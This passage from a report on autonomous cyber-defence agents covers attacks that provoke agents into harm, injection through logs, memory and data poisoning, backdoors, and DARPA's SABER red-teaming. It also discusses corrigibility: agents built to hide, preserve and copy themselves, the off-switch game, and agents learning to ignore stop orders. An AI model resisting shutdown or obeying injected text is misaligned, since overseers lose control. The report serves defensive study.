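The frozen reports are a mild example of a more general attack, in which an intruder provokes the agent into doing the damage. Suppose an agent isolates any part of a vehicle that seems to be sending malicious messages. An intruder in the media system can't break into the navigation module, but can send messages on the vehicle bus that seem to come from it. The detector correctly reports an attack, and the agent responds by isolating the healthy navigation module.

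Several designs from earlier sections would be vulnerable to this. If a cruise control brakes at every alert, an attacker can apply the brakes by sending any message that looks suspicious enough. An attacker could exploit the drones' canary method in the same way by forging whistles.

This changes how to interpret a detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent's detector raises ten alarms for real intrusions and five by accident. If the agent isolates a part each time, it is right in two cases out of three. If an attacker then learns how to set off the alarm and does so 85 times, the agent is right in only 10 cases out of 100. Before the attack, automatic isolation was worthwhile if a correct isolation prevented more than half as much harm as a mistaken one caused, but now a correct isolation has to prevent more than nine times as much.

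The detector is as accurate as before in ordinary traffic, but the attacker now controls how often it is wrong. Tests with only accidental false alarms therefore can't show that automatic isolation is safe. Testers would also have to try to trigger isolation deliberately.

The most direct defence is to require evidence from a source that the attacker doesn't control. For example, a bus that identifies the physical port each message came from would show that the media system had sent a particular message. The agent can also start with a limited response that expires automatically, and engineers can cap how many parts it may isolate at once. These measures all take time, so they suit a suspicious navigation message better than a false brake command. The attacker may also try to block the second source to keep the agent waiting for confirmation.

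### Logs and memory

An intruder who can edit logs can hide the evidence of a break-in. If the agent is a language model, the intruder may also be able to give it orders through those logs. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the agent doesn't keep its instructions separate from the material it examines.

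Authenticating a log's source doesn't fully protect the agent, because a genuine log can still contain text that an attacker chose, such as the name of a file or device. CyberLLM, the vehicle defence with a guard, accepts only inputs from authenticated sources, but such a log could meet that requirement. It seems safer to pass the model only the fields it needs and to have a separate program limit what the model can do after reading them.

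The swarm study included a related attack, in which the attacker inserted an invented decision into the agent's memory of past rounds. None of the five defence layers detected it. The drones followed the attacker's exact plan in 1.6% of rounds, compared with 0.2% or less when the attacker falsified live reports against the full defence. The attacker gained a little influence, but losses didn't increase.

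The swarm's log is harder to alter afterwards because each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. This helps investigators, but it doesn't stop a compromised module from supplying false information for the system to record.

### Messages from other agents

An agent that trusts its neighbours can pick up false beliefs from a single captured agent and pass them on. Xu and colleagues list spreading false information and disrupting teamwork among the threats to groups of language-model agents. They find that research on these risks is still exploratory, while defences for a single model's prompts are well established.

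A captured agent can sign messages with its own valid key, so the receiver needs to check a message's content as well as its signature. The swarm's cross-check does this by comparing a reported link with the drones' positions. This works for physical claims, but a warning that a neighbour has malware is much harder to check from outside.

Agents can wait to act on such warnings until other agents report the same thing. If an attacker has captured at most k agents, reports from k + 1 different agents must include at least one from a healthy agent. Each agent must report what it observed itself, because a healthy agent that repeats a false warning adds no evidence. A small or scattered group may never have enough agents that observed the same event.

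### Training data and updates

An attacker can also interfere before the vehicle sets out. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points where a military AI system can be attacked, several of them during development. An intruder could break into the database of training examples or alter the model directly. Someone with no access to either could stage misleading scenes where the developers' sensors will record them.

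This kind of tampering is called data poisoning. It can make a model worse in general or give it a backdoor, which leaves it behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. A poisoned piloting agent might misjudge the ground when it sees a certain marking, and a poisoned cyber-defence agent might ignore one type of traffic. If an agent keeps learning during missions, an attacker could also repeat suspicious behaviour until the agent learns to treat it as normal.

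Ordinary testing is a weak defence against backdoors. If the trigger appears in one scene in a million, a test of 10,000 random scenes has only about a 1% chance of including it. Developers can protect the agent better by recording where their data came from, limiting who can change it and searching for triggers.

Updates let one successful attack reach a whole fleet. A digital signature protects an update from tampering on its way to the vehicle, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the update in the developer's systems before it was signed. Releasing the update to a few vehicles first should reveal sabotage that takes effect immediately. A dormant backdoor would probably go unnoticed, so operators also need a way to restore an older, trusted version.

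*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund teams to try to compromise models at leading AI companies. It recommends separate exercises for specialists in network intrusion and in machine learning, because few people are expert in both. The machine-learning teams would work on isolated copies of the training systems. These exercises would also matter for vehicles whose builders use commercial models, since the builders may be unable to inspect the training data.

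### The agent's own privileges

An intruder who takes over an agent like AICA gains its administrator privileges, and the resulting commands may look like routine defence. Sometimes the intruder doesn't need to take over the program. Xu and colleagues also describe attacks that hijack an agent's actions or abuse its tools.

Organisations are giving agents more work. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a US Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. The added risk depends on what the agents can change. An attacker who takes over an agent that only reads network records can use it to mislead its operators, but not to disconnect anything.

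Silent Shield, the satellite detector, takes this caution furthest by only sending alerts. But an agent on a platform that nobody can reach needs some power to act. Engineers can still restrict it to a short list of reversible actions and have a separate program carry them out. The operators' stop command also needs protection, because an attacker could forge it to disable a healthy agent.

Keeping the agent's model secret also offers some protection, because it gives attackers less chance to test their methods. The search that produced the CHAI signs needed only answers from the target model, and the Trident attackers did their damage after practising against defenders that never changed. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may get a copy of its agent to practise on. Encrypting the stored model would make this harder, but would help little if the agent runs on a commercial model that anyone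 can query.

### What anyone has shown outside the laboratory

DARPA's SABER programme started from the premise that nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. *Future Program* (2025), the notice that announced the programme, concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings.

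The premise covers only attacks on AI, not every deception of an autonomous machine. It therefore excludes the reported capture of a military drone, mentioned by Khanfor and colleagues, in which someone deceived the drone's navigation. CHAI comes closer to contradicting the premise, since its attack worked with paper signs and a real camera, without access to the models' inner workings. But that test used a small robot car in a hallway, which is still far from an operational setting.

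SABER is supposed to provide the missing evidence. Its red team will combine physical objects, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The team is due to spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine attacking a drone, with four experiments in each period. A question in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) identifies the ground vehicle as RACER, which has cameras and lidar. DARPA answers that the red team must consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough.

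The main measure for the ground vehicle is its average speed. If it averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, its remaining performance is P = 12/20 = 0.6. Bastian combines this with the time T and cost C of producing the attack, both on a normalised scale, into a score for the red team:

R = 1 / (w_P P + w_T T + w_C C),

where the weights w add up to one. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, R is about 1.9. If the team cuts C to 0.2, R rises to 2.3, an increase of 23%, although the attack does no more damage than before. Cheaper attacks are a greater threat, so it makes sense to count cost, but anyone judging the vehicle's safety will need to see P separately. Average speed also misses an attack that sends the vehicle quickly to the wrong place.

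The programme's exercises focus on "discriminative" AI, which classifies what it senses rather than generating text, so they may provide little evidence about vision-language models like those in CHAI.

News of SABER since then has mostly concerned contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If work began in February 2026, when the BAE award became public, the ground-vehicle exercise would end around March 2027. It is therefore too early to draw conclusions from the lack of results.

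Civilian researchers are also developing ways to test for these attacks. *RedPhys* (2026) presents a platform for attacking models that guide physical actions, because earlier tests mostly checked whether chatbots would produce harmful text. *White paper* (2026) describes software that searches a simulator for situations in which automatic emergency braking fails. It could also search for failures under jamming or spoofing, which the paper lists as a next step.

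*DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (Defence Blog, 2026) reports that RACER's software finished its final tests and was ready to move to US military units in January 2026. *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October the US Army tested whether other autonomous platforms could cope with electronic warfare in Morocco. That test is useful evidence about jamming, but an attacker may still be able to deceive the AI in a vehicle that survives jamming.

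## How do defensive agents cause harm when nobody attacks them?

An agent can do serious damage by mistaking an ordinary event for an attack and responding to it. It may even shut down parts of the system before any alarm, as Co-Decyber's simulated agents did when they learned pre-blocking. Attacks on most platforms are rare, so for nearly all the time an agent is running, any drastic action would be a mistake.

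### Why most of an agent's actions could be mistakes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent checks a vehicle bus ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. In 1,000 hours it makes 36 million checks and raises 360 false alarms, or about one every three hours. If one real attack occurs in that time and the agent has a 95% chance of catching it, the share of its actions that are justified is

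0.95 / (0.95 + 360) ≈ 0.3%.

The same false-alarm rate can work quite well where attacks are more common. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector never missed an intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. The vehicle's result is much worse because it has only one attack in 36 million checks, whereas one record in 50,000 on Axelsson's network belongs to an intrusion.

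Axelsson doubted that real detectors could achieve such a low false-alarm rate and still catch at least half of all intrusions. He also expected that a security officer who received too many false alarms would start ignoring every alarm, as happened in one of the weapon tests that GAO reviewed.

One remedy is to wait for confirmation, for instance by acting only after three alarms in a row. This would filter out almost all false alarms if they were independent, but a loose connector can cause a long run of them. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause like this, the agent will still make 36 mistakes. Waiting for two more checks also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly when attackers are rare, and to ignoring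 every signal, which makes the detector useless.

Independent evidence can help more. Suppose a second detector monitors the vehicle's movement instead of its messages. It confirms one in 100 of the first detector's false alarms and 90% of the real attacks that the first detector catches. The agent then makes only 3.6 mistakes on average, though it also misses more attacks. The gain would be smaller if one fault, such as a drop in voltage, could mislead both detectors.

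| When the agent acts | Mistaken actions in 1,000 hours | Share of actions justified |
|---|---|---|
| After any alarm | 360 | 0.3% |
| After three alarms in a row | 36 | 2.6% |
| When a second detector agrees | 3.6 | 19% |

A milder first response makes each mistake less harmful, though it doesn't change these numbers. An agent that acts on every alarm is worth having only if a correct action prevents more than 379 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Recording extra data might meet that condition, but restarting the brake controller on a motorway almost certainly would not. Wasif and colleagues note that recent proposals for vehicles favour gradual reductions in function and cross-checks between different parts of the system.

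The best-documented failures come from automatic systems other than defensive AI agents. The parts that failed in the Boeing 737 MAX, the Patriot missile system and CrowdStrike's security software contained no AI. Waymo's cars are AI agents, but they are designed to drive, not to provide cyber defence.

### One bad sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to The Daily World's *FAA calls for changes to how new planes are certified*. In each case, a single faulty sensor had caused a protective system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

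The sensor measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains in its review of the aircraft what happened when the sensor wrongly reported a large angle:

1. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose.
2. The pilots used an electric switch to move it back.
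3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset itself.
4. Five seconds later, it lowered the nose again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the tail surface they normally use to raise or lower the nose.

The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS didn't use it. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. On the Indonesian aircraft, the faulty sensor was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine factors that contributed to the accident, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

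After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA then required a design whose safety doesn't depend on how quickly the crew carries out such a procedure. The new software compares readings from both sensors, allows MCAS to act only once per event, and stops it before the pilots lose control of the nose.

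MCAS followed fixed rules, but relying on one sensor is just as dangerous for an AI agent. MCAS's repeated commands may be even more relevant to cyber defence. REACT tries another response if the detector still reports an attack, and CyberLLM makes its next attempt at least one level stronger. If a broken detector keeps reporting an attack that doesn't exist, no response will seem to work, and the agent could take increasingly drastic action. The agent should therefore also treat a continuing alarm as a possible sign that the detector is broken.

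Boeing's two-sensor solution is less complete for other agents. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. When the sensors disagree, MCAS can safely do nothing because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A piloting agent on an uncrewed aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a third source of evidence or a way to fly without either sensor.

### Mistaking friends for enemies: the Patriot shootdowns

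During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had otherwise worked well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. It would therefore have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only attacks.

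But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to an error rate of only about one in 20,000 sorties, but those two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets, the other nine of which were missiles.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how one of the mistakes happened. A Patriot computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

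The Patriot also sent the Tornado an automatic radio challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. An unencrypted code might have identified it instead, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded those codes.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

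No AI was involved, and people launched the missile, but the case is still a warning about using lost links as a reason to let an agent act alone. The battery was acting alone partly because its links were poor, and better links could have helped it recognise the Tornado. Losing contact may make it necessary for an agent to act alone, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

Agents also risk causing harm when they treat silence as a sign of hostility. The canary method, for example, can't distinguish a captured drone from one with a broken radio, though its response is much milder than firing a missile.

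The lesson about waiting is harder to apply. A minute was enough time for the Tornado to change course, but an agent facing a false brake command has far less. Waiting is also dangerous when the threat is real, since an anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that doesn't help on a platform they can't reach.

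### A faulty update: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers from intruders. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can load early and block malware directly. But an error there can crash the whole computer. In July 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

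CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that the company had defined with 21 fields, although the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this did no harm. Every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read the missing value, which crashed Windows.

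Several checks failed to catch the error. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that validated updates was written as if the software would supply 21 values. Several earlier updates had worked, but none had used the faulty part. CrowdStrike also hadn't released the update in stages.

Falcon uses AI to detect threats, but CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from its AI models. Falcon is still the closest of these cases to a cyber-defence agent, because it was deployed security software with extensive privileges. AICA agents would have similar privileges and could all receive a faulty update at once.

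CrowdStrike classed the update as configuration data, not code. A learned policy is also mostly data, a large set of numbers that determine how the agent behaves. Engineers who replace those numbers should test the new version as thoroughly as they would new code, even if the program that runs it hasn't changed.

Recovery would probably be harder on a vehicle. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online within ten days, but an office computer can wait for a technician, whereas a drone may crash while its computer is restarting. However, military platforms with intermittent links would have some of the protection of a staged release, because they would receive an update at different times. Robotaxis with good connections would not.

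### One unfamiliar situation for a whole fleet: Waymo

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025).

The cars were programmed with the correct rule, which is to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

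An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 140 a minute. If cars send 50 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait more than four minutes for an answer.

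Designers of cyber-defence agents often recommend that an agent ask a person for help when it is uncertain, which is also a sensible policy for a single car. With many agents, this works only if their requests come at different times. Identical agents in the same unfamiliar situation will all need help at once, so staffing based on average demand can be far too low.

Waymo's cautious policy had worked in smaller power cuts. During this one, the company paused its service and had cars pull over before returning them to their depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should help with dark traffic lights, but not necessarily in other emergencies. The autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025),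 wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would also respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut off the mobile network, which would prevent any request from getting through.

Eleven months later, the cars had the opposite problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November.

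Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. But it had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the department said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo's strong overall safety record doesn't show whether its cars are safe on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

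The cars were too cautious during the power cut, which they could mostly handle, but at the construction site they kept going when they should have stayed out. Making a fleet bolder or more cautious in general would fix one of these problems and risk worsening the other, so the cars need to recognise which kind of situation they are in.

These are failures of AI agents in everyday service, so the lessons apply directly to other piloting agents. Copies of the same cyber-defence agent could also misread an unfamiliar situation in the same way, for example by mistaking a new but legitimate software update for malware. If several copies agree that they have found an intruder, their agreement is weak evidence because they probably share the same blind spot.

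### When sensible responses combine

Agents can also cause harm together when each follows a reasonable rule. Suppose a vehicle has two radios, each with its own cyber-defence agent. An agent that suspects an intruder shuts down its radio, assuming the crew can use the other one. If both agents do this at once, the vehicle loses all radio contact.

Suppose two agents each wrongly keep their own radio off 0.1% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both radios are off only 0.0001% of the time. But if a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a shared cause, such as a voltage drop, both radios are off about 0.01% of the time, or 100 times as often. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal how often both radios are off at once.

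There seems to be no published case of AI cyber-defence agents in service disabling a system together, but that isn't very reassuring because hardly any such agents are in service. So far, the danger is mainly a concern in design work and examples like this one. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), an early paper on AICA, says that a group of agents must be safe and reliable as a whole. It lists the agents' collective rules and the safety of the systems they defend among the challenges, but doesn't report any tests.

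Harmful interactions have occurred in other systems, though. In October 2025, a failure in automated, non-AI software made a major Amazon database service unreachable in one region. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, blames a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the order in which processes act. The software manages the records that tell other computers where to find the database. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that one program plans how to distribute traffic and another updates the routes. AWS had separated the two tasks to make the service more reliable, but the race condition left an empty record that the automation couldn't repair.

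Besides the two Patriot shootdowns, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. Each side reacted to an apparent threat, but the fighter had a human pilot, so the incident only partly resembles two automated defences reacting to each other.

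The closest observed case with AI happened during the San Francisco power cut. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Stopping to wait for advice may have been reasonable for each car, but together the stopped cars helped create gridlock. Smith suggests that clearing it could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The two radio agents would have a similar problem, because each would need to know that the other had shut down its radio before it could tell that it should turn its own back on.

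## Who controls an agent that cannot be reached?

A person who could reach both radio agents could order one of them to turn its radio back on. But a cyber-defence agent has to protect itself from enemies who may try to find it, alter it or give it orders, and those protections can also keep out its own operators.

Kott and colleagues set requirements for AICA that conflict. They want the agent to hide from malware, resist tampering and preserve itself, and in exceptional cases to copy itself to another friendly computer. They also want a person to be able to observe, direct and modify it "when a need arises and circumstances permit". AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its legitimate operators correct it or switch it off. An agent that hides well, resists every change and survives attempts to remove it may not be very corrigible.

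### How defences against false commanders shut out real ones

| The agent must | Reason | How this can hinder its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Malware will try to find and destroy it | Its messages are harder to send and receive |
| Resist tampering | An enemy may send false orders | It may reject a genuine order |
| Preserve itself | A dead agent can't defend anything | An order to remove it resembles an attack |
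| Copy itself | It can replace a compromised agent | A stop order has to reach every copy |

When Blue-17, the agent in the earlier scenario, contacts its command node, it splits the message into small pieces, hides them in ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. This makes the message harder for an enemy to spot but easier to lose. If a message has 20 pieces and each has a 95% chance of arriving, the whole message gets through only 36% of the time unless the agent resends the missing pieces.

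Kott and colleagues also describe how an agent should take orders. For example, an agent that finds a suspicious program might ask its command node whether to delete it. If a reply arrives and the agent can verify the sender, it checks whether it can carry out the order, answers "will do" or "cannot do", acts, and reports the result. If no reply arrives, it decides alone.

This procedure keeps out impostors as long as only real commanders have the cryptographic keys for signing orders. If an enemy steals a working key, the agent obeys the enemy. The agent may also ignore real commanders, because an attack on the command post may destroy its keys, or interference may corrupt a signature on the way, and the agent can't tell an order with a missing or corrupted signature from a forgery.

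Stricter checks on orders usually make the agent less likely to obey an enemy but more likely to ignore a real commander. Sometimes a better design can reduce both risks. Suppose a stop order requires one key, which the commander can use 90% of the time and an enemy has a 5% chance of stealing. If the agent instead accepts an order signed with any two of three keys like this, the real commanders can give the order 97% of the time, and the enemy's chance of being able to give it falls to 0.7%. These figures assume that whether one key is unavailable or stolen doesn't affect the others. Jamming can cut off all three key holders at once, and then the extra keys don't help.

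In an appendix on security, the AICA report recommends a protected chip that helps verify the agent's software. But existing chips of this type check the software only at start-up. Malware that altered the running agent could make it reject genuine orders without the check detecting the change.

Copying makes a stop order harder to enforce. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that any sub-agents or successors an agent creates also respect shutdown commands, but they still have to receive those commands. If a stop order has an independent 90% chance of reaching each agent, it has only a 59% chance of reaching an original and all four of its copies. The article that introduced Blue-17 suggests that several devices should approve a copy before the agent makes it, and that a copy should delete itself if it ends up outside the intended network.

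The same article warns against letting an agent stop sending requests to its command node because it has learned that they are usually fruitless. An agent that learns from experience could easily draw that conclusion on a jammed network.

### Why Kott would set the limits in advance

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, calls AICA "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He thinks the natural safeguard, a person who can intervene at any moment, would probably make things worse. If a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, a passenger who rarely drives is unlikely to react better than the car. Kott expects people to do even worse in cyber defence, where there is far more information and events are much shorter.

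He would rather have people shape the agent's behaviour before it starts work, by choosing its goals, decision rules, training examples and tests. Once it is running, supervisors can observe it and change its goals or limits without rushing. A protocol agreed in advance would govern how the agent and a remote centre hand control to each other. In exceptional cases, the agent might contact a person, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

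This is a good answer for decisions that take a fraction of a second, but it is less convincing for mistakes that last. A passenger may not be able to react in time to avoid a pedestrian but can easily notice that the car has been driving the wrong way for ten minutes. Similarly, an agent that wrongly shuts down a radio might leave it off for hours, giving a person plenty of time to correct the mistake.

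People also need a communications link to change the agent's goals, and Kott assumes that malware may have cut or faked that link. While the agent is out of contact, people control it only through what they decided beforehand. The 2019 architecture does not specify what should trigger the fail-safe mode.

### The off-switch game

Even with a perfect link, an agent might have a reason to resist a stop order, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this problem with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

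- It can act immediately, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the values the robot thinks possible and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the human allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

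Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

An informed human would stop the action in the bad case, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. This gain comes entirely from the human's knowledge. If the switch stopped the robot at random, a stop would carry no information about the action. A random stop one time in five would reduce the value of waiting to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the value of acting immediately.

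This argument for deferring depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is sure that an action is good, it has nothing to learn from the human and may lose by waiting. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it would be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty should reflect how much it knows.

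The human also has to be a good judge. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If an operator misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e with the numbers above, so it stops being better than acting when e reaches one third. The remote operator of a jammed vehicle may see only an occasional status report, and could plausibly be wrong that often.

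*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the AI knows things that the human doesn't. In these cases, even an AI that is helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less, so a narrow radio link between an agent and its operator won't necessarily make the agent defer more.

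These results don't describe today's cyber-defence agents, because neither fixed playbooks nor the learned policies in the CAGE Challenges estimate what their operators want. But a learned policy could resist shutdown without making such an estimate. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a learner might respond to interruptions by learning to disable the button used to interrupt it.

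### When an attacker can forge a stop

In the original game, only the human can press the switch. Now suppose an attacker can forge stop orders, and that they block a share f of the justified actions. Forged stops don't matter for the bad actions, because the human would have stopped those anyway. Deferring is then worth

8(1 − f).

When forged stop orders block half of the justified actions, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting immediately. If they block more than half, the agent would do better to ignore every stop order.

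Out of 100 proposed actions, 80 are good and 20 are bad. At the break-even point, the agent receives 20 genuine stop orders and 40 forged ones, so one stop order in three is genuine. If it ignored all 60, it would gain 400 points from the good actions it was told to stop and lose 400 from the bad ones.

An attacker can therefore weaken the operators' control without breaking into the agent. The attacker sends forged stop orders until the agent learns to ignore stop orders, including real ones the operators send later.

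Forged stops can more easily make deferring worse than acting immediately when the agent proposes fewer bad actions. If only 5% of the proposed actions are bad, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5(1 − f), where f is the fraction of justified actions that forged stops block. Deferring is then worse once f exceeds about 11%.

For this reason, it seems unwise to let the agent decide whether obeying stop orders is worthwhile. It would be safer for the agent to always obey a stop order with valid signatures, and never let orders without them affect its trust in those that have them. Designers can still use the calculation to decide how strong the signatures need to be.

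What a stop order does should also suit the platform. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. An aircraft that switched off its piloting agent in mid-air would crash even if the order was genuine, so "stop" should probably mean "land". For a cyber-defence agent, it could mean handing over to a simple playbook, so that a forged stop order would weaken the defence but not remove it.

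### Choosing what to do when the link drops

Once the link is gone, the agent receives neither stop orders nor permission to continue, so it needs a rule for silence. Suppose carrying on wrongly costs 100, stopping needlessly costs 5, and p is the probability that carrying on is wrong. The agent should stop if

100p > 5(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. It therefore has to be more than 95% sure that it is right to carry on, and few of the agents in earlier sections could justify that much confidence.

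But if an agent always stops when it loses its link, anyone who can jam the link can stop the agent without stealing a key or forging a signature.

Jamming also makes a needless stop more harmful. A needless stop does only 5 units of harm if a hill has blocked the signal, but it might do 100 if an enemy has jammed the link to prepare an attack, because the platform is left undefended. If jamming causes one in ten lost links, a needless stop does 14.5 units of harm on average and the threshold rises to 12.7%. If jamming causes half of them, the threshold rises to 34%. Designers can't simply take jamming's share from past records, because enemies will jam more often once they learn that the agent stops.

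Designers have four main options for what the agent does next:

| Rule | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | A drone with enough power and reliable navigation | A jammer can end the mission |
| Continue | Short gaps, or tasks that are dangerous to interrupt | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Limited authority that expires | Links that fail often but come back | A patient jammer can wait for it to expire |
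| Orders fixed beforehand | Situations that people can foresee | The orders may not fit what happens |

#### Returning home

Returning home suits a drone with a camera because abandoning the mission usually does little harm. But if the purpose of the jamming was to get rid of the drone, returning home achieves it. The return flight may also reveal where the operators are, and false satellite signals could divert the drone. The nearest equivalent for a cyber-defence agent is to restore the platform's computers to a saved state, but that state may contain the flaw the intruder used to get in.

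#### Continuing

Under the AICA procedure, the agent continues to operate and makes its own decision if its command node doesn't reply. This makes sense against malware, which can keep operating while the link is down. But the procedure doesn't limit how long the agent may act alone or how drastic its actions may become.

#### Authority that expires

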